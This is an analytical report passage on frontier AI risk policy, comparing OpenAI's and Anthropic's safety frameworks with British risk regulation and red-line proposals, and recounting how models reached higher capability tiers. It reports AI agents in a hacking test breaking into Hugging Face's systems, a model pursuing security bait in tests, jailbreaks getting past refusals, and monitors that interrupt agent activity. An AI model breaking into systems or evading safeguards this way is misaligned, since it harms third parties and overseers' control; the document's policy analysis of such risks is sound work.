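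This method was seriously flawed because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if a persistent user can still get the answers with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round the refusals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the old approach "deeply confused" for this reason. OpenAI had promised to look for the "worst known case" with the safeguards on, so its staff could have included jailbreaks in the second round of tests. Even then, the score would have been a poor guide to safeguards that work in other ways. For example, restricting access to trusted customers lowers *p* but would not have changed the score, because a model gives the same answers whoever its customers are.

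In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the second round of tests as a "flawed approach". Staff now list the ways a release could lead to severe harm and match safeguards to each one. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. They might measure refusals by how much effort expert testers need to get past them, and monitoring by the share of harmful requests it catches. Restricting access to trusted customers also counts as a safeguard.

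### Did the new wording loosen the standard?

Two hypothetical cases help compare the old "medium" limit with the 2025 rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

In the first example, a model can teach a novice to make a known pathogen. Its filters block plain requests but fail against jailbreaks that anyone can find online. The model could have passed in 2023 if testers used only plain requests. It should fail in 2025, because staff have to show that the filters are robust. In the second example, only one novice in a thousand gets through the filters, after weeks of work. A strict tester in 2023 would still have rated the worst known case "high" and blocked the release. In 2025, OpenAI's leaders could decide that the risk was small enough because so few people would succeed.

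OpenAI's new rule can therefore be stricter about weak safeguards and more lenient about strong ones, which is a more sensible way to treat residual risk than its earlier standard. OpenAI emphasised that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

Other changes did loosen the framework. "Medium" had a written definition for each danger, but nobody has defined "sufficiently", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the word would fit any level of danger equally well. OpenAI also now takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. In 2023, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scores, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only where it thought a release warranted it and good testers were available. According to the commentary, OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise, so the practical loss may have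 been small.

OpenAI improved how it assesses residual risk but weakened its promise about how much it would accept. Its leaders make the final decision, which explicitly includes "accepting any residual risks".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's separate document on its legal obligations, requires it to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. OpenAI also uses safety margins, such as treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That margin guards against underestimating a model's capability, but a developer could also overestimate its safeguards, and guarding against that would need a separate margin.

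### How Britain's safety regulator divides up risk

Other industries have had to state how much risk they may impose on people. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station in England. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable for workers and the public. According to HSE, Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie how risk is evaluated, and that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation.

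HSE responded with a scheme of three regions, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. The boundaries between regions are usually levels of a person's yearly risk of death from the hazard.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
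| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Keep adding precautions until the next would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Maintain existing precautions |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the same regions to chemical plants and other sites where a major accident could happen. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".

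HSE's scheme combines features of a ladder and a red line. The effort it requires rises with the risk, and ordinary benefits cannot justify exceeding its upper limit. HSE applies that limit to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a very dangerous process can be tolerable if its containment is good enough. Most red lines for AI instead forbid a capability or a behaviour.

The middle region is in one way stricter than a tier of an AI ladder, because a chemical plant there must add any further precaution that is worth the cost. A developer may be finished once it has installed the safeguards its tier requires, though it could apply the same test to them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. To judge whether doubling the monitoring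 would be worthwhile, OpenAI would also have to estimate how much risk that would remove.

HSE's figures can't simply be copied into an AI policy, because they apply to the risk each individual faces. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people at random from a world population of eight billion. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1.25 in a million, barely above the broadly acceptable region, yet few people would call a 1 percent yearly chance of a million deaths nearly acceptable. For accidents that could kill many people at once, British practice uses a separate measure called societal risk, which permits a lower frequency as the number of possible deaths rises. A limit for AI catastrophes would have to be based on societal risk.

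### Could an AI company publish a number?

OpenAI puts figures on severity in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers, among other risks, the chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But when it explains how it decides to accept a risk, it doesn't say what probability would be too high.

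Critics have a good reason to want a figure. Without one, a developer can follow the second ladder in the example above, where the risk climbs with every tier, and never violate its policy. Even the capability thresholds leave room for this. According to the commentary on OpenAI's rewrite, the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The number of people who could carry out an attack differs ten-thousandfold between those two readings.

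The usual reply is that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough yet. HSE chose its upper limit for workers because it was close to the risk people already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, which could be estimated from recorded deaths. Developers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. In 2023, OpenAI called its estimates of risk levels "speculative". It also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

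The uncertainties in *p* and *f* multiply. If experts put each somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the residual risk is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. A company could meet almost any limit in that range by choosing convenient assumptions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that numerical targets cause trouble even in industries with long accident records. HSE's upper limits, for example, cover all the hazards a person faces at a site, so an operator that compares the risk from one accident scenario with the whole limit will make the site look safer than it is.

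However, a limit states how much risk people are willing to bear, and they can decide that before anyone knows how risky a model is. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that HSE's three regions apply to all risks, "whether or not they are quantifiable". Publishing a limit would force a developer to admit when its evidence was too weak to show that a model met it. The disagreement is then about whether the developer can go ahead, which depends on who has the burden of proof. It must wait if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can go ahead if somebody else has to prove that the risk is above it. "Sufficiently minimize" puts the burden on the developer in principle, but its own leaders decide when it has met that burden.

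Developers could also publish figures for the parts of the calculation that they can measure. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds worrying activity in training. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A company could make similar commitments about its filters, such as releasing a model only after a team of experts has tried and failed to break them for a stated number of hours. These figures would not give the total risk, and attackers may be more inventive than testers. But if a company used the same measures at every tier, outsiders could see how much its safeguards improved as its models became more dangerous.

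### Judging a model against its competitors

Some developers now also consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a competitor has released a model that creates a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and releasing a second, better protected model would raise the total to 5.1 percent. The total risk is terrible, but the second model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Holding it back would barely reduce the risk, and its developer would lose customers to the competitor that created most of the risk.

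But every developer can make this argument at once. If two companies sell equally dangerous models without safeguards, and would-be attackers need only one, withdrawing either model alone removes almost none of the risk. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though together they are responsible for all the risk from the two models. Small additions can also accumulate. If ten developers each add half a percentage point of risk, the total rises by five points.

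In 2025, OpenAI set conditions for using the argument. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this clause, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but its author does not trust OpenAI to keep them more protective than the other developer's. Even if every company followed such a rule, the others could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

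Anthropic moved further in this direction with each major revision. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund write that the next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

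Before 2026, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Under Version 3.0, it begins with less demanding safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and if it can match them at a similar cost.

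Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund think this openness is better than keeping the pause commitment and relying on the escape clause, which would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Some of that incentive remains, because Anthropic still writes the reports, but readers can now see the two judgments separately. Anthropic could report that the overall risk from AI is unacceptably high and still justify releasing its own model. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke a much weaker reaction than a pause would.

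## What is the case for a single red line?

People who want red lines want governments to agree in advance on what no AI system may do, so that nobody can later weigh the danger against a product's benefits. They don't think a company should be free to call the overall risk from AI unacceptable and still release its next model.

### What the proposals forbid

The best-known proposals contain several lines. IDAIS drew five at its Beijing meeting in March 2024. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. IDAIS left the tests for later research, so the second column below gives only the most obvious kind of evidence for each line.

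| What the line forbids | What would show a crossing | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | In a test, it makes a working copy or a better successor on its own | Whether one general approval could cover many copies |
| Actions that unduly increase a system's own power | Logs of it acquiring money or access that its task did not need | How much is undue |
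| Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | People do much better at the task with the model than without it | How much is substantial |
| A system that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own | It completes such an attack in a test | How large the losses must be |
| A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Evidence that contradicts how it behaved in tests | How anyone would notice if the deception worked |

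IDAIS proposed one set of measures for all its red lines. It wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments restrict the distribution and use of dangerous models. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

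The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines endorse no particular line but give examples. Some would restrict how AI is used, such as bans on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Others would restrict the systems themselves, such as bans on the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and on building systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check compliance, while national regulators would license advanced systems and severely penalise violations.

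The campaign declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* comes closer to a single red line for AI as a whole. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus.

### What happened to the 2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments for an agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By the start of December they had not reached one. In their timetable, the organisers envisaged a more modest step by the deadline, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments to launch them.

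Politicians have started to talk about drawing lines on AI. The UN's human rights chief called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). At the end of November, the British prime minister urged nations to "draw a line in the sand" on human control of AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. But its four proposed guardrails, which include openness about risks and checks by independent experts, are general duties and set no threshold at which anyone must stop.

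The closest governments have come to a threshold is a call that Finland and Norway launched in September. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call had 22 signatories but did not specify the thresholds, and that the United States and China had not signed.

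In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados that closed with a declaration making a political appeal, not an agreement. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

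The Global Call's organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The record on autonomous weapons, one of their examples, is discouraging. Talks in Geneva ended in November with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger terms. By contrast, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, and states seem to accept red lines most easily in such cases.

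### A limit that rivals can find on their own

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such a choice a focal point, an option people pick because they expect others to pick it too. He applied the idea to war, where enemies may have to settle on limits without negotiating. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit, but "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom.

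The case for a single red line in AI policy assumes that rival developers might hold back if each expected the others to do the same. They cannot inspect each other's models closely or negotiate over every release, so they need a limit that each can identify independently. A flat prohibition is easier to identify than four tiers with different safeguards, so rivals are more likely to converge on it.

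The last step of this argument is weak. "No gas" stands out because it is zero, whereas a model's ability to help with weapons rises gradually, and even a textbook helps a little. "No substantial help" is therefore closer to "some gas". A rule against AI launching nuclear weapons is a natural focal point, and a rule against systems copying themselves without approval may be one too. Rules on biology and hacking are not, because someone has to decide how much help is too much.

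Judging by the campaign's own workshops, experts seem to agree more readily on which subjects need a red line than on where to draw it. The Global Call's organisers report that six areas of danger came up at every workshop, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas and notes that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus.

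Uncertainty about where the line belongs can also undermine cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups play a game in which everyone lost money if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually contributed enough, while groups that knew only its range almost always fell short. Governments could agree on an arbitrary line for AI, but each would still be tempted to believe that the real danger lay beyond it.

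### Too low or too high

If a line is too low, developers will cross it before most people see any harm, and governments may ignore it. The line on cyberattacks that IDAIS drew in Beijing may be an example. OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's Critical tier for hacking in September 2026, two and a half years after IDAIS drew the line. A model with that much skill could surely cause serious financial losses, so on a plain reading Astra is over the line.

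No government had adopted IDAIS's proposal, so this isn't a fair test of an enforced red line. But IDAIS's priorities also seem to have shifted. The scientists who signed its later London Declaration warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. They asked for protection of critical infrastructure and stronger safeguards on frontier models, which are the kind of measures that graduated safety levels require.

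A line that is too high, by contrast, may stop developers too late. If they must stop only at superintelligence, they may already have built it by the time everyone agrees that it qualifies.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, doubts that a single line could come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk but late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance. He wrote in 2026 that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". His evidence was the "zone of ambiguity" in biology, which Anthropic had not left more than nine months after it applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

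IDAIS's burden of proof is a possible answer, because it would require a developer to stop once it could no longer show that its model was below the line. Anthropic would have reached that point in May 2025. The Global Call's organisers add that waiting leaves less technical and political room to intervene.

This solves the problem of evidence, but governments would still have to be persuaded to accept the burden of proof before they had seen clear danger. Karnofsky thinks he overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe. Some critics of company policies would rather limit the computing power used in training. Regulators could measure that without resolving any dispute about biology, but the limit would also block some harmless large models.

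### Small steps towards the line, and large ones across it

Red lines might also leave less room for bargaining, because there is no next tier to negotiate over. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) described a child who, told not to go into the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single step seems worth a punishment. Under graduated safety levels, a developer can make similar progress with official approval. Once it has installed the safeguards for one tier, it can present the next tier as a modest addition.

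People can still dispute where a single red line falls, just as parents and children can argue about what counts as being in the water. Anthropic had to keep clarifying its single threshold for AI research. A developer would have far more reason to argue about definitions if crossing the line meant a permanent stop than if it meant another round of security work.

A flat rule also does little to influence how far someone goes. Stigler (1970) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Penalties need to rise with the severity of the offence to give people a reason to choose a lesser one, an effect Stigler called marginal deterrence.

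Suppose each point of capability adds $10 million to a model's value, and the red line is at 6 points. The regulator catches one crossing in four and confiscates the model's entire value. A developer that stops at the line earns $60 million. A 7-point model earns 0.75 × $70 million, or $52.5 million on average, while a 9-point model earns $67.5 million. Any model above 8 points earns more on average than stopping at the line, so in this example the red line deters small breaches but leaves large ones more profitable than complying. The regulator could catch more crossings or add fines and prison sentences, but penalties that rise with the size of the breach are a feature of graded schemes.

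A bare prohibition gives a developer no reason for extra care below the line. It requires no more safeguards for a model at 5.9 points than for one at 2, although the first may be almost as dangerous as a forbidden model. Placing the burden of proof on developers helps here too, because the developer of the 5.9-point model would struggle to show that it was below 6. In practice, few campaigners propose a bare prohibition. IDAIS would require registration below its lines, and the Global Call's organisers want to build on the companies' existing frameworks, some of which already require a halt at their highest level.

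### A visible breach, and the Syrian red line

Outsiders can punish a broken promise only if they can see that someone broke it. Building a forbidden model is a clearer breach than using filters that fall slightly short of tier 3 requirements. Developers who expect everyone to notice a breach should be more reluctant to commit one. But a visible breach also puts pressure on whoever promised to respond. If the response would require large sacrifices, developers may doubt that it will come.

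The United States had this problem in Syria's civil war. On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that would change his calculus, but he didn't specify how many weapons would cross the line or what he would do. In June 2013, his administration concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and promised more support to the opposition in response. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died.

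Obama decided to order air strikes but first asked Congress to authorise them, which it was far from certain to do. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. By June 2014, Syria's declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes had left the country. But the attacks continued. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack in April 2017, and this time the United States bombed an air base.

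Scholars draw different lessons from these events. In *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, Bowen, Knopf and Moran (2020) treat them as two separate attempts at coercion. The threat failed to deter the August 2013 attack but then helped make Syria surrender its declared weapons. They doubt that a show of resolve backed by bombs is enough to make coercion work.

Obama's critics thought he had damaged American credibility by not striking in 2013. Research on earlier crises offers them some support. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) found that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. But Press (2005) had argued in *Calculating Credibility* that leaders judge a threat mainly by whether the other side has the power and the interest to carry it out now, and pay little attention to its past behaviour. His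 study covered crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. Syria doesn't settle this dispute, because Obama gave up the strikes in return for something valuable.

Two parts of the case are still useful for AI. The first is that the small attacks brought only a mild response, and a much larger attack followed. This doesn't prove that the mild response caused the escalation, but a government that announces a red line for AI should decide beforehand how it will respond to a small or doubtful crossing.

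The second is that the later agreement had a better line than Obama's. It banned possession rather than large-scale use, and inspectors could count the tonnes that Syria had declared. The Global Call's organisers cite the same convention as a model, since its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons worldwide. Syria later used sarin, which shows that counting declared weapons can miss those a government doesn't declare. Model weights are much easier to hide than chemicals, but the data centres used to train frontier models are not.

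Credibility is probably a harder problem for AI than it was in Syria. Obama was threatening a limited military operation against someone else, but if a company carries out a promise to stop training, most of the burden falls on the company itself. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its next thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without a pause that could last for years, or something with a similar effect. He thought it would be unwise for Anthropic to do that alone, and the company changed the policy before any model tested it.

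A threat is more credible if carrying it out does less harm to the government making it. Restricting market access, as IDAIS proposes, would hurt most governments less than shutting down a leading developer of their own. French President Emmanuel Macron has endorsed a similar idea, which would make market access conditional on accepting a set of AI security principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A coalition could begin without the United States or China, but the leading developers in those two countries have very large home markets, so they might accept losing access to the coalition's markets and continue anyway.

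## What have developers done when a model reached the next tier?

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to a new tier by adding safeguards and releasing the model. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the two companies announced four times that a model had reached a new tier, or that they were assuming it had because they could not rule it out. Anthropic reached its threshold for help with known weapons, and OpenAI reached High for biology, High for hacking and then Critical for hacking. Only Critical for hacking came with a known pause in training, partly because of a break-in by other OpenAI models. Both companies also stopped or postponed work when no tier required it.

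### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

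Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as proactive. It also explains that the policy required the higher standard unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, so the safeguards were less optional than "proactive" suggests. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

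Anthropic announced no delay. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need the safeguards, but the company began preparing them then because it expected that a later model might need them.

The new measures against misuse were narrow. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, checked users' prompts and the model's answers and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get long chains of useful instructions out of a model. It did not try to block every fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to train new classifiers on what they found.

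Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access and a new limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit helps because the weights are large. If a model took up a terabyte and a thief could copy only a megabyte per second without being noticed, the theft would take more than eleven days.

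On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it called a minor revision. It no longer had to protect the weights against, say, an expert engineer who planned to sell them and had no government backing. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among the improvements it still had to make. It had dropped a requirement in an area where it knew its defences needed work, though that doesn't prove it would have failed the earlier standard.

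### The promise to define ASL-4 first

Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete reported that the company had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

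Obsolete accepted that the thresholds existed but pointed out that Anthropic had originally also promised to write "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The policy in force in May 2025 contained no detailed tests of this kind. A reader then objected that Anthropic had replaced the promise openly and recorded the change in the changelog.

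Anthropic did not formally break a rule, because it had withdrawn the promise seven weeks before the release. Published tests would still have been useful, because Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4, and outsiders had little to check that claim against.

Anthropic kept the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if later evidence put Opus 4 below the threshold. But a series of more capable models followed, and in September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

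### OpenAI's first two models at High

OpenAI also prepared before it first crossed a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

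By then, OpenAI was applying the release rule it had rewritten in April, under which its leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking, again as a precaution. OpenAI announced no pause with either launch. It says it strengthened its defences against hacking with each later release, although the models stayed in the same tier. For GPT-5.6, it added detectors that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. So an outsider who knew only the models' tiers would have missed a real change in how well OpenAI protected them between February and July.

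### A revised weapons threshold and Mythos 5

Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the definition to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, although it acknowledged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

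These two statements are compatible, because a model could save a skilled team a lot of work and still not reach CB-2, which requires that it can in effect replace rare expert talent. The revision changed the result only if Mythos 5 met the old definition but not the new one, and the timing alone does not show that this was the case.

Anthropic has released models of this class in two forms. Fable, the public version, has filters that block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks. Mythos is the same model with looser filters, for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

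Later models came closer to CB-2. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found that this model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked on hard scientific problems with the model's help, some involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

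thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above. This is a fair complaint. The scores have risen with each model, and if Anthropic doesn't choose a cut-off in advance, it can always describe the latest rise as modest.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI is the only company known to have had a model reach the top tier of its ladder, and Astra was the first to do so. This overlapped with a separate emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

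OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began using monitoring systems to check the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the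 release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models because of hacking concerns.

The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. The same day, the company announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

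It is hard to establish how much of the delay was due to the tier. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports that the company did not regard the changes as solely a response to the break-in. But on 1 September, OpenAI said it took the two-week pause after the break-in to harden its training systems. OpenAI has a stronger case for crediting the tier with the stricter controls it introduced on 7 August, the day after its finding about Astra.

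OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### What the tests of Astra showed

OpenAI first gave Astra a benchmark called ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but it might have seen these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported.

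Experts then led tests against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack that could run commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many well-defended critical systems, or to completely new kinds of attack. Its published results cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that this evidence fell short, but it did not, even though the label brought heavier requirements.

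It required safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra causing harm on its own initiative. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell by a factor of almost five. Further filters come after this layer, but OpenAI has not published a comparable failure rate for all the layers combined.

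To guard against the second danger, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from that test and some security systems as bait. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also released Astra with monitors that automatically stop activity they flag as unauthorised, and it warned customers that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

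OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the delay was.

### Crossings since October 2026

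In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, another model that it rated Critical for hacking. The company had already been through the procedure once and had safeguards to build on.

Anthropic's disputed case involves its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, the company struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds at the time. It published a sabotage report on the model because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

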